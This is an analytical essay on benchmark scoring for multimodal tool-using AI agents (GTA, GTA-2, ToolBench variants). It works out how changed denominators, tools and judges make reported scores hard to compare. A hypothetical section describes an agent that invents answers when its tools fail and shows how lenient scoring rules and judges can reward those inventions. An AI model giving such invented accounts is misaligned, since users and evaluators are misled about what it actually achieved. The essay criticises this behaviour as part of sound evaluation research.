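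T3-Agent, from December 2024, is a small open model that accepts images and is fine-tuned to use tools. Its developers had GPT-4o mini generate 20,000 example tasks with solutions, then fine-tuned MiniCPM-V-8.5B and Qwen2-VL-7B on them and tested both on GTA. As a baseline, they ran models without this fine-tuning, using the same tools in Hugging Face's agent framework, HF Agent.

This set-up differs a lot from the one Wang and colleagues used. The model looks at the images itself, whereas most of GTA's original models relied on tools for that. It writes Python code instead of JSON calls, so it can do arithmetic without a calculator tool. One of its tools also passes free-form questions about an image to GPT-4o mini. GTA's OCR tool only returns the text, but in the receipt task from the first section, this agent could ask GPT-4o mini how much the food cost. GPT-4o mini could then do nearly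 all of the task, including deciding which goods are food.

Because the agent uses different tools, its calls no longer correspond to GTA's reference tool chains. The original ToolAcc, which checks whether a model picks the annotator's tool, would therefore make little sense. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* redefines ToolAcc as the accuracy of "tool selection and answer summary". It also adds CodeExec, the percentage of the agent's code that runs without errors. AnsAcc keeps its name but now measures only whether the predicted answers are correct.

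The T3-Agent team almost certainly changed AnsAcc too, by counting only the objective tasks. GTA's original AnsAcc covers 172 tasks, of which 156 are objective and 16 subjective. In a test of how much training data the agent needs, T3-Agent scored 43.59% with 6,000 examples, 48.08% with 12,000 and 52.56% with 20,000, which match 68, 75 and 82 tasks out of 156. The team also added eight AnsAcc scores to the main results, and 156 is the only total up to 229 for which all eight correspond to whole numbers of tasks. One side experiment, in which T3-Agent worked without seeing the images, does not fit, because its score of 10.67% matches 16 out of 150.

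The main results table lists GPT-4's original 46.59% in the same AnsAcc column as T3-Agent's scores, and the team concludes that T3-Agent does better than the original agent with GPT-4. The two scores have different denominators, but the effect of this can be estimated. GPT-4's score over 172 tasks equals about 80.1 marks. The subjective tasks supplied at most 16 of these, so GPT-4 must have solved between 65 and 80 of the objective tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-4o solved between 56 and 71.

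| Agent | Tools | Published AnsAcc | Objective tasks solved, out of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original agent | GTA's | 46.59 | 65 to 80 |
| GPT-4o, original agent | GTA's | 41.52 | 56 to 71 |
| GPT-4o, HF Agent | T3-Agent's | 57.05 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini, HF Agent | T3-Agent's | 57.69 | 90 |
| MiniCPM-V-8.5B, HF Agent | T3-Agent's | 33.97 | 53 |
| MiniCPM-V-8.5B, T3-Agent | T3-Agent's | 52.56 | 82 |
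| Qwen2-VL-7B, HF Agent | T3-Agent's | 42.31 | 66 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, T3-Agent | T3-Agent's | 53.85 | 84 |

T3-Agent's better version therefore solved between four and 19 more objective tasks than the original GPT-4 agent. It still leads after the change of denominator, but the change of tools probably matters more. GPT-4o solved at least 18 more objective tasks with T3-Agent's tools than with GTA's, although the version of GPT-4o may also have changed. Using the same tools as T3-Agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both did slightly better than it did.

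The comparisons with the untrained models are much cleaner because they used the same tools and questions. Training raised MiniCPM's score by 29 tasks and Qwen2-VL's by 18. If the two runs in each comparison are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, or nearly nine tasks. MiniCPM's gain is well beyond chance, and Qwen2-VL's is about two standard errors. T3-Agent's score was 82 tasks with two filters on its training data and 78 without them, a difference too small to show that the filters helped.

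The ToolAcc scores may be based on even fewer cases. For four of the eight agents, both the ToolAcc and CodeExec scores correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 41. The total could also be a multiple of 41, but none of GTA's task groups has that size. On ToolAcc, T3-Agent with MiniCPM scored 65.85% and GPT-4o scored 63.41%, which the team takes as a sign that its trained model reasons better about tools. If the total is 41, the scores are 27 and 26, and the conclusion depends on a difference of one case.

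### SPORT and a difference of one task

Later studies reused T3-Agent's tools and its results table. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPORT, which starts from the trained Qwen2-VL-7B version of T3-Agent. The agent receives generated tasks and tries five actions at each step. A language model picks the best action based on the tool results, and the agent is then trained to prefer it to the other four. On GTA, the agent takes only one action per step, as T3-Agent does.

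SPORT's AnsAcc is 60.26%, which again fits a set of 156 tasks, with 94 correct. It solved ten more tasks than T3-Agent and four more than GPT-4o mini. Its lead over T3-Agent is 6.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the standard error of 5.6. The comparison is fairly designed, since both agents use the same model, the same tools and apparently the same task list, but a single test on 156 tasks can't establish that SPORT is better.

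Li and colleagues varied how many solved tasks SPORT collects before each round of training. With 200, 500 and 1,000 tasks per round, AnsAcc was 56.41%, 57.69% and 57.05%, or 88, 90 and 89 correct answers. They conclude that 500 offers a good balance and explain why smaller and larger rounds might be worse, but the scores differ by only one or two correct answers.

Their table repeats the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o scores, again in the same column as scores for agents with other tools. The repeated scores are now two papers removed from the run that produced them, and readers have to go back to the GTA paper to find out which tasks they cover.

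### ReGRPO and the wrong kind of toast

*ReGRPO* extends this line of work by training the agent to recover from failed tool calls by writing a short diagnosis with an error type, the evidence for it and a plan for fixing it. With the same Qwen2-VL-7B model and tools as SPORT, the agent reached an AnsAcc of 67.66%, compared with SPORT's 60.26%.

It is unclear how many tasks ReGRPO's 67.66% is based on, because it doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 156, 172 or 229. The score could be an average over several runs or include partial credit on subjective tasks. Either would make the 7.4-point lead over SPORT harder to interpret, because SPORT's score looks like a plain count of objective tasks. ReGRPO's other GTA scores have the same problem, and no total of 229 or fewer tasks could produce both 67.66% and the 68.49% of a variant with an extra training reward.

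The comparisons within the study are more useful than the one with SPORT. An agent that learned from the same kind of reward but wrote no diagnoses scored 64.51%. Free-form diagnoses raised the score to 65.34%, and structured ones raised it to 67.66%. If the scores cover 156 tasks, structured diagnoses gained about five tasks over writing none.

*ReGRPO* also explains how it marks answers. Each task has one or more lists of acceptable phrases, and an answer must contain at least one phrase from every list, regardless of capitalization. The paper calls this GTA's official rule. The lists solve a problem from the previous section by letting an annotator accept both "62.5%" and "five out of eight". But the paper's description of the rule omits GTA's forbidden phrases, and one of the paper's examples shows why these matter.

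The user supplies a menu and asks for one salad and one sandwich that together cost no more than 10.9 yuan. The reference answer is Garden Green Salad (7.95) and Toast (2.95), which total exactly 10.90. The agent read the menu, wrote code to try every combination and found the right pair. But the menu also lists French Toast at 5.95 and Garlic Toast at 3.95. An agent that suggested the salad with French Toast would go over budget by three yuan, but its answer would still contain both "Garden Green Salad" and "Toast", so it would pass unless a forbidden phrase excluded it.

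### TraceR1 and a score that lost its label

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called TraceR1 to predict several future steps before each action. The agent carries out only the first predicted step, looks at the result and plans again. TraceR1 uses the same tools and metrics as T3-Agent, and its AnsAcc on GTA averaged 56.7% over three runs. It reached 50.2% without its second training stage, in which real tool results determined the reward.

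Their table gives GPT-4o an AnsAcc of 57.1%, a ToolAcc of 63.4% and a CodeExec of 95.1%. These are HF Agent's results from December 2024, rounded, but the row is labelled only "GPT-4o", and the table omits the original score of 41.52%. GPT-4o scored 57.1% in one particular agent, with another model answering its questions about images, but a reader who knew only this table would attribute the score to GPT-4o alone.

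The Wizwand scores from the previous section match those in the TraceR1 table, so the GPT-4o score is more than a year older than the March 2026 date listed on Wizwand. A 2026 version of GPT-4o therefore can't explain why the score is higher than the original.

Liang and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from other reports, so the table may mix scores counted in different ways. GPT-5's 60.9% fits 95 of 156 tasks, but GPT-4.1's 58.4% doesn't fit any whole number out of 156. TraceR1's 56.7% doesn't fit an average over three runs of 156 tasks either. The table also leaves out SPORT, whose 60.26% is higher than TraceR1's score and just below GPT-5's.

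The study also tested agents on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require web searches and document reading. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the score from 33.4% to 59.3% on GAIA but only from 57.1% to 60.9% on GTA. With this toolkit, something other than the main model may now be limiting the GTA score, such as GPT-4o mini's reading of the images or the phrase matching, but the published totals do not show which.

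### LOTS and the official harness

Zhang and colleagues kept GTA's official harness and tool server and changed the task list instead. Their method, LOTS, tries to find out which tools an agent needs for each type of task. It records the agent's answer *y* and then measures how much less likely the model finds that answer when the output of one tool is missing from its input:

*I*(*s*) = *L*(*y* | full record) − *L*(*y* | record without tool *s*).

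Here *L* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Tools with a high average *I* stay on the list for that type of task, and the agent no longer sees the others. Measuring *I* does not require correct answers, although the researchers used some to choose each list's length.

The study used only three types of task, all with numerical answers, so that a program could mark them without judgement: arithmetic on text in an image, arithmetic on counted objects, and facts from the web. These types have 130 tasks, of which 112 were for testing. The study also changed the marking rule to require an exact match with the reference answer, which avoids false matches such as finding a 2 in "12 eggs". The table converts the published percentages to numbers of correct answers out of 112.

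| Model | No tools | All 14 tools | List chosen by LOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 45 | 51 |
| Phi-4-14B | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 27 | 33 |

The first column shows how the models perform without tools, a baseline that the original GTA results lack. They answered only 2% to 6% of the questions correctly, so guesses and remembered facts contribute little on these tasks. This finding doesn't carry over directly to AnsAcc, which includes partial credit on subjective tasks and accepts any answer that contains the right phrases.

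The tests used the same questions, tool server and marking rule for every tool list, and the same split for each model's lists. The table is therefore good evidence of how a shorter list affects a given model. Only Qwen2.5-14B did worse with a shorter list, by one task. With one run per model, the gains of five or six tasks are uncertain, but Qwen3-8B's gain of 13 tasks is more convincing.

None of these percentages is an AnsAcc in the original sense. Qwen3.5-9B's 40.2% (45 of 112 tasks correct with all the tools) is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's original 41.52%, because the task lists and marking rules differ. The official harness does make a fair comparison possible. Someone with the original GPT-4o episodes could select the same 112 tasks and apply the exact-match rule without running any tools. T3-Agent's set-up does not allow this, because no one can tell from an old episode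 what the agent would have done with other tools.

### CodeTool's 580 tasks

Most of the ToolBench studies had to deal with many tasks whose APIs no longer responded. In CodeTool, which has the agent write Python code step by step, Lu and colleagues kept 580 of StableToolBench's 765 solvable tasks. They dropped the rest partly because stored replies were missing, and the cuts were very uneven.

| Test group | Original ToolBench | StableToolBench | CodeTool |
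|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 200 | 163 | 131 |
| I1-Tool | 200 | 158 | 118 |
| I1-Cat. | 200 | 153 | 122 |
| I2-Inst. | 200 | 106 | 92 |
| I2-Cat. | 200 | 124 | 100 |
| I3-Inst. | 100 | 61 | 17 |
| Total | 1,100 | 765 | 580 |

The filter removed 20% of the tasks in the first five groups but 72% of the I3 tasks, which combine tools from different categories. This makes sense, because a task that needs more APIs is more likely to be missing a reply from one of them. The remaining tasks are therefore no longer a fair sample of the original mix, and few of them are the kind that most need several tools to work together.

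The small size of I3 also makes the average sensitive to single tasks. Guo and colleagues average the scores of the six groups. If a study did the same with these 580 tasks, one more solved task in I3 would raise the overall score by almost one point, while one in I1-Inst. would raise it by 0.13 points. An average over all 580 tasks would count every task equally, but I3 would then make up only 3% of the score. Either method is defensible, and a reader needs to know which one a study used.

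StableToolBench cuts off very long API replies, which can leave JSON that a program can't read, so Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild these replies as complete JSON. Closing a few brackets would be harmless, but the model might also fill in data that the API never sent. They kept the same snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but gave it clearer criteria for the labels Solved, Unsolved and Unsure after finding that different models disagreed about how fully an answer must resolve a request.

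Clearer criteria are probably an improvement, and a shared set of reproducible tasks is a reasonable basis for comparing agents. However, this is a new score, although it is still called SoPR. An agent that scored 60% on the 765 tasks could score higher or lower on the 580 without any change in ability. Scores can be safely compared only among agents that attempted the 580 tasks with the same replies and the same judge instructions.

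### ParaTool and separate judges

In *ParaTool*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) kept all 765 tasks, which involve 2,098 tools. Their method replaces each tool's written documentation with a small set of trained weights. At each step, a second network decides how strongly to apply each tool's weights, so the agent's prompt can be much shorter. The researchers removed StableToolBench's test requests from the training data and collected an average of 75 examples per tool.

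Keeping the full list makes it easier to compare ParaTool with other work. However, the test groups that measured how well ToolLLaMA handled unseen tools can't do the same for ParaTool, which needs training examples for a tool before it can use it. A high score on those groups shows that ParaTool learned the tools well.

Yu and colleagues report that ParaTool improved the pass rate by 9.71% relative to strong baselines that had the documentation in the prompt. The gain in percentage points depends on the baseline's pass rate. If the baseline solved 40% of the 765 tasks, ParaTool would solve 43.9%, or about 30 more tasks. If the baseline solved 60%, ParaTool would solve 65.8%, or about 45 more. Guo and colleagues found that similar runs of one agent varied by three or four points, which is close to the smaller of these gains.

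Scores on a fixed task list can still depend on the judge. Suppose a study compares two ways of writing tool descriptions, using one judge for the GPT agents and another for the Qwen agents. If each model keeps the same judge throughout, the study can show which description works better for that model, but not whether GPT beats Qwen, because any difference between them could come from the judges. Guo and colleagues' change of judge in May 2024 was enough to reverse the order of GPT-4 Turbo and an older GPT-3.5.

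Even the comparison between the two descriptions could be misleading if one of them changes the style of the final answers and the judge scores that style higher. Scoring a sample of the episodes with a second judge would show whether this is happening.

### One hundred episodes, four scores

A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring rule alone can change an agent's score. An agent attempts 100 tasks. The APIs work for 70 of them, and the agent solves 42 of these, fails 21, and gives seven answers that the judge marks as unsure. For the other 30, none of the APIs work. The agent tries everything and reports that nothing worked in 24 of these, and invents an answer in the other six.

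The table shows how these episodes score under four rules, assuming that the judge recognises the invented answers and knows which tasks are impossible. An Unsure verdict counts as half where a rule allows partial credit. For ToolEval, that value is an assumption because its written rules do not assign one.

| Outcome | Episodes | Solved only | Working tasks only | ToolEval's written rules | Every dead-API task passes |
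|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs work, solved | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| APIs work, unsure | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| APIs work, unsolved | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APIs dead, honest refusal | 24 | 0 | Left out | 24 | 24 |
| APIs dead, invented answer | 6 | 0 | Left out | 0 | 6 |
| Score | 100 | 42 / 100 = 42% | 45.5 / 70 = 65% | 69.5 / 100 = 69.5% | 75.5 / 100 = 75.5% |

The same behaviour scores from 42% to 75.5%, depending on the scoring method. The 42% is how often a user got what they asked for on the day of the test. The 65% is closer to the agent's skill when its tools work. The 69.5% also includes credit for honesty about failures. The 75.5% is the hardest to defend because it includes credit for the six invented answers, but it follows from the simpler procedure that Guo and colleagues describe for the original ToolBench.

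The choice of rule can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second agent solves 46 of the 70 working tasks and fails the other 24, with no unsure cases. When the APIs are dead, it always makes something up.

| Rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only | 42% | 46% |
| Working tasks only | 65% | 65.7% |
| ToolEval's written rules | 69.5% | 46% |
| Every dead-API task passes | 75.5% | 76% |

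The second agent wins under three of the rules, although few people would want to use it. Only ToolEval's written rules penalise its 30 invented answers. A study that removes tasks with dead APIs therefore removes some noise, but also the cases that would expose this behaviour. The best solution is probably to report both the share of working tasks solved and the share of impossible tasks on which the agent admitted failure. These are 65% and 80% for the first agent, and 65.7% and 0% for the second.

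All of this depends on the judge recognising invented answers. A judge given only the request and the final answer might accept all 30 of the second agent's inventions, which would raise that agent's "solved only" score from 46% to 76%.

### When a score becomes a training label

The scoring rule has further consequences when researchers use scores to train another model. CodeTool does something close to this. From each step of a practice episode, Lu and colleagues let the agent continue in several ways and recorded the share of continuations that succeeded, LR. They combined this with a penalty for long episodes:

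*R* = *α*^(1 − LR) · *β*^(*τ*/*L*),

where *τ* is the average number of remaining steps, *L* is a constant, and *α* and *β* are constants between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5 and the length penalty is ignored, a step from which three out of four continuations succeed gets 0.84, and one from which none succeed gets 0.5. A second model then learns to predict *R* from the unfinished episode, and during a test the agent chooses the step with the best prediction, plus a point if its code runs.

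What such a model learns depends on which episodes are labeled "success." Suppose someone used the 100 episodes above to train a system that warns when an agent is about to fail. Under the "solved only" rule, all 30 episodes with dead APIs are failures, so the system would learn that repeated connection errors predict failure. If every dead-API task passes, those 30 episodes are successes, and connection errors would predict success better than anything else in the data. The system would then give no warning when the user needed one.

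ToolEval's written rules would cause a subtler problem, because the system would learn to accept honest refusals. That is sensible if it is meant to catch dishonest agents, but not if it is meant to tell users when they won't get a result. The labels should therefore distinguish outcomes such as solved, honest refusal, invented answer and other failure. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem differently, by choosing practice requests whose APIs still worked. Their model therefore has less opportunity to learn the wrong lesson from dead APIs, but it also gets less practice at handling them.

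### What a study should report

A page of extra information would remove most of the uncertainty in these studies. How much a study needs to report depends on whether it follows a published scoring rule or changes it.

| Item | If the study follows the published rule | If the study changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | The dataset version and number of tasks | The identifiers of the removed tasks, the reasons, and the number left in each group |
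| Tools | Their versions, the dates of the run and any stored replies | The same, plus a known model's results with both the old and new tools |
| Judge or marking program | The exact model version, instructions and number of votes | Verdicts from the old and new judge on the same episodes |
| Denominator | The number of correct answers as well as the percentage | The same, plus the treatment of unsure, impossible and subjective tasks |
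| Scores | The original name | Both the old and new scores on the same episodes, under different names |
| Baselines | Published scores, if everything above matches | New runs, or old episodes marked by the new rule |

The most valuable thing for a study to report is both old and new scores on the same episodes. If T3-Agent's developers had also scored the subjective tasks, they could have reported the original AnsAcc over 172 tasks alongside their own score over 156. Readers would then not have to work out from the decimals how many tasks each score covers. For GTA this takes very little work, because a program scores the answers. For ToolBench it requires more calls to a judge, but still far less work than running the agents again.

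Rescoring old episodes is enough only when the scoring alone has changed. If the tools have changed, the baseline agents need to be run again with the new ones. T3-Agent's developers reran GPT-4o with the new tools, and its score rose slightly above their own agent's. A table that includes such a run should name both the model and the agent, so that later papers do not shorten "GPT-4o with HF Agent" to "GPT-4o".

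Publishing each agent's result on all 156 tasks would help even more than publishing totals. SPORT solved 94 tasks and T3-Agent 84, but the totals don't show how often the agents disagreed. Suppose SPORT solved 12 tasks that T3-Agent missed, and T3-Agent solved two that SPORT missed. If the agents were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard error of about √(12 + 2) ≈ 3.7 tasks, so a lead of ten would be strong evidence that SPORT is better. If the counts were instead 40 and 30, the standard error would be about √70 ≈ 8.4 tasks, and the same lead could easily be luck.

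## GTA-2 in April 2026 and the scoring of finished work

The original GTA tasks end in a short answer or a simple image, but people also ask agents for whole pieces of work, such as a sales report or a lesson plan. In April 2026 Wang, Liu and colleagues, who include five of the seven original GTA authors, released GTA-2 to cover such requests. It keeps the 229 original tasks as GTA-Atomic and adds 132 longer ones as GTA-Workflow. Each GTA-Workflow task ends in a deliverable (a file or other finished product), and the score depends on its quality.

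### Short tasks and long ones

GTA-2 has two parts. GTA-Atomic tests whether an agent can use tools precisely in a short task with a definite answer. GTA-Workflow, according to the project's documentation, measures what an agent accomplishes more than whether it predicts the next tool call correctly. Keeping the old tasks lets researchers compare new agents with those of 2024. A model that does badly on both parts may have trouble with the tools themselves.

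In 2024 Wang, Ma and colleagues criticized other benchmarks for their AI-generated requests, single-step tasks, dummy tools and text-only inputs. The maintainers' 2026 paper repeats the complaints about generated requests and dummy tools, and adds that benchmarks involve too little coordination across a whole system.

GTA-Workflow's tasks include data analysis, teaching, planning, creative design, marketing strategy and information retrieval. The original annotators wrote variations on 15 examples, but for the new tasks the team collected real workflow requests from two main sources and rewrote them in a "human-in-the-loop" process, which combines human work with automated steps. The subjects should therefore be closer to what people want from agents, although the wording may not be the users' own.

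The new tasks in GTA-2 use more types of input than GTA's images, and more tools than GTA's 14. Testers still need keys from Serper and Mathpix.

### From one goal to many checkpoints

GTA-2 divides each task's goal into sub-goals, and divides those again where necessary, until each is specific enough to verify. These sub-goals are the checkpoints, and they form a tree with the user's request at the top. A list of phrases can't be used to grade work such as a marketing plan, because two good plans may have hardly a sentence in common.

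A judge then scores the deliverable against each of the smallest checkpoints, at the bottom of the tree, and these scores are combined upwards into a score for the whole task. A task counts as a success if it scores at least 7 out of 10. The judge is apparently an OpenAI model, since testers are instructed in the documentation to set an OpenAI key for the evaluation software even when the agent runs on a local model.

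If each goal's score is the weighted average of the scores of its parts, the calculation is

*S*(*v*) = the judge's score, if *v* has no sub-goals,

*S*(*v*) = ∑ *w*ᵢ *S*(*v*ᵢ), if *v* has sub-goals *v*₁, *v*₂, …,

where the weights *w*ᵢ under each goal add up to 1. The calculation is recursive because the same rule applies at every level.

In an invented example, a café owner supplies a spreadsheet of the year's sales and asks for a report with a chart and a recommendation about what to sell next year. The judge scores each of the smallest checkpoints from 0 to 10. The weights are also invented.

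| Checkpoint | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales figures** | 0.4 | 8 | 5 |
| – The monthly totals are correct | 0.5 of the figures | 9 | 0 |
| – The report names the best-selling drink | 0.5 of the figures | 7 | 10 |
| **The chart shows the figures in the report** | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| **The recommendation follows from the figures in the report** | 0.4 | 5 | 10 |
| **Whole task** | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

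Report A's figures score 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8, and the whole report narrowly passes with 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.2. If the judge had given the recommendation 4 instead of 5, the total would have been 6.8, and the report would have failed.

Report B passes by a wider margin even though its monthly totals are wrong. The chart matches those totals and the recommendation follows from them, so the report gets full marks for both. A stricter author might have required the chart to match the spreadsheet. The owner would probably consider the report useless, so an author could also make correct totals a condition for passing.

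The tree has an advantage over a plain list of checkpoints. Suppose the author replaces the checkpoint for monthly totals with 12, one for each month. In the tree, the 12 share the old checkpoint's weight, so Report B still scores 8.0. If every checkpoint counted equally, Report B's score would fall from 7.5 to 2.0 just because the author had described one part of the work in more detail.

### Different ways to define success

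Other recent benchmarks of long tasks also use several checks but set different standards for a pass. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, with an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and the leaderboard reports partial credit separately. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests scientific work, requires 99.9 points out of 100 to pass and runs its judge three times on each criterion. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) sets its pass threshold at 0.80 and reports average completion alongside the pass rate.

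These choices have a large effect on the score. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others. It would score about 25% (0.95²⁷) under a rule that requires passing all 27, and nearly 100% under a rule that requires passing at least 70% of them.

A threshold of 7 out of 10 is fairly lenient by comparison. It makes some sense for creative work, which rarely meets every criterion fully, but a deliverable that passes may still need fixing before the user can use it. An average score would help show whether the failed deliverables came close to passing or fell far short.

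### Nineteen tasks out of 132

The best models succeeded on 14.39% of GTA-Workflow tasks, which matches 19 out of 132. Frontier models scored below 50% on GTA-Atomic, and Wang, Liu and colleagues call the difference a "capability cliff".

The low score is strong evidence that the tested systems could not reliably do this kind of work, especially given the lenient threshold. The exact percentage is uncertain because there are so few tasks. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 21%, and two models that differ by four or five tasks may be equally good.

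The comparison with GTA-Atomic is less informative because GTA-Atomic gives partial credit for subjective answers and matches phrases in objective ones, while GTA-Workflow converts a judge's scores into a pass or fail. Lowering the passing threshold from 7 to 5 would narrow the gap between the two sets of results even if the agents stayed the same.

Mistakes that accumulate over a longer task could cause a large drop in the completion rate without the sudden loss of ability that the word "cliff" suggests. GTA-Atomic's reference chains average about 2.4 calls. If an agent completes half of the tasks of that length, and each additional call is as likely to go wrong as the earlier ones, it would complete 14.4% of tasks with just under seven calls. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes.

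The harness may have made the drop larger. The documentation's sample configuration for GTA-Workflow limits a ReAct agent to ten turns and the example model, Qwen1.5-7B, to 4,096 input tokens. The leaderboard runs may have used higher limits. If they also stopped after ten turns, some agents probably ran out of turns before they could finish and check their work. OSWorld 2.0's leaderboard, by contrast, allows 500 steps by default.

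The newest GTA-Workflow leaderboard in the documentation dates from April 2026, so the 14.39% score describes the models of that spring and doesn't establish the limit of what agents can do in December. InternLM's *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 agent tasks, added the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Those results can't be converted into GTA-Workflow scores because the tasks and grading differ.

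### Feedback from the checkpoints

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that agents did better when given feedback based on the checkpoints. This suggests that agents could fix some failures once they knew more clearly what was missing from their work.

The size of such a gain is hard to interpret because the checkpoints also determine the score. In the café example, a message that the monthly totals don't match the spreadsheet would raise the score by helping the agent do better work for the owner. If a hidden checkpoint required the report to mention staffing, a message about that would also raise the score, but by revealing a grading criterion, even if the owner had never wanted staffing mentioned.

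AnyTool raised a similar problem in 2024 by using GPT-4 both to decide when to retry and to grade the final result. A useful control for GTA-2 would give the agent the same number of attempts but only a general instruction to check its work. Any further gain from specific feedback would come from the information it contains rather than the extra attempts. Grading the final product on separate checkpoints would show whether it had improved in ways the feedback did not mention.

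Scores with feedback can still be relevant to real use, because a company that commissions a report may have a list of requirements it could give the agent. The score without feedback better represents a user who makes a request and expects the agent to work out the requirements.

### Manus, OpenClaw and the default harness

GTA-2 can also test complete agent products. By default, a model works inside Lagent, an agent framework, and the evaluation software OpenCompass runs the test. Developers can connect their own agents to OpenCompass. If a product doesn't allow this, a tester can give it the task and grade only the result. The documentation lists Manus, Kortix and OpenClaw as systems that testers can evaluate this way.

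A practical benefit of grading deliverables is that a finished report can be graded whatever software produced it. The original step-by-step scores need a record of each tool call, which a closed product may not provide.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that advanced frameworks such as Manus and OpenClaw substantially improved workflow completion. They conclude that harness design matters as well as model ability. This is plausible, since a harness that saves intermediate files, recovers from errors and lets the model work longer should help with a long task.

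Comparing Manus with a model in Lagent doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because Manus comes with its own tools, instructions and limits, and its makers decide which models it uses. If Manus does better, that may be due to the harness, a better search tool or a larger budget. The result is still useful to someone choosing a product.

OpenClaw allows a cleaner test because it can run different models. A researcher could run one model in both Lagent and OpenClaw, with the same tools and time limit, and then repeat the test with a second model. Suppose the first model completed 19 tasks in Lagent and 40 in OpenClaw, while the second completed 12 and 33. Each model would have completed 21 more tasks in OpenClaw, and the first would have led by seven in both harnesses. If the second model had instead completed 45 tasks in OpenClaw, the ranking would depend on the harness, so neither model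 would be better in general.

InternLM separates these questions by publishing two leaderboards for WildClawBench. One tests many models in OpenClaw, and the other runs the same model and tasks in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Hermes Agent. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) focuses on the model. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, uses one fixed version of the opencode harness for all 191 tasks and disables the harness's own tools, so every agent must use the same 27 tools.

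*Harness-Bench* (2026) also gives every combination of model and harness the same starting state. In one task, an agent has to sort through 10 messages and 11 attachments from a group of six people, update a register and remind only those whose documents are missing. The messages are on a local service, so they stay the same from one test to the next. GTA-2 uses web searches, so two harnesses tested in different weeks could find different information.

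### What a judge can add and what it can miss

Checkpoints can score far more kinds of work than GTA's original method, and they can test meaning more precisely. In the lunch task from an earlier section, a checkpoint could require that the mother's meal contain no chicken, which would catch an answer that swapped the two meals. A judge that can view images could also check a finished picture directly, not just the arguments of the tool calls.

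Like StableToolBench's trained evaluator, a judge that sees only the finished product may miss invented information. *Claw-Eval-Live* reduces this risk by also using tool-call records, service logs and known correct data, and it uses a judge with written criteria only where necessary. *FrontierChallenge* excludes tasks whose results are purely subjective, but GTA-Workflow includes creative design and marketing, where a judge's opinion is harder to avoid.

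The judge's errors matter more when agents complete few tasks. Suppose an agent completes 13 of the 132 tasks, and the judge correctly passes all 13 but also wrongly passes 5% of the other 119. The agent would then appear to complete about 19 tasks, the same as the best score in April, and nearly a third of its reported successes would be false.

A high rate of agreement with human graders would not rule this out. If people agreed that 19 deliverables were good enough and 113 were not, a judge that failed all of them would still agree with the people 86% of the time. A useful check would count the good deliverables the judge failed and the bad ones it passed. It should include many cases near 7 out of 10, where a small disagreement can change the result.

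People should also review the checkpoints themselves. A human and a language model could agree that Report B's chart shows the figures in the report, and both would miss that the figures are wrong. To find such errors, a reviewer would have to open the spreadsheet and judge the whole report without seeing the checkpoints.

GTA-2's software can grade saved deliverables, so testers can change the judge model without running the agents again. If a provider withdraws the judge model, a group that has kept its deliverables can grade them all with a new one. The makers of a closed product such as Manus can change it at any time, so the saved deliverables may be the only way to repeat the comparison.
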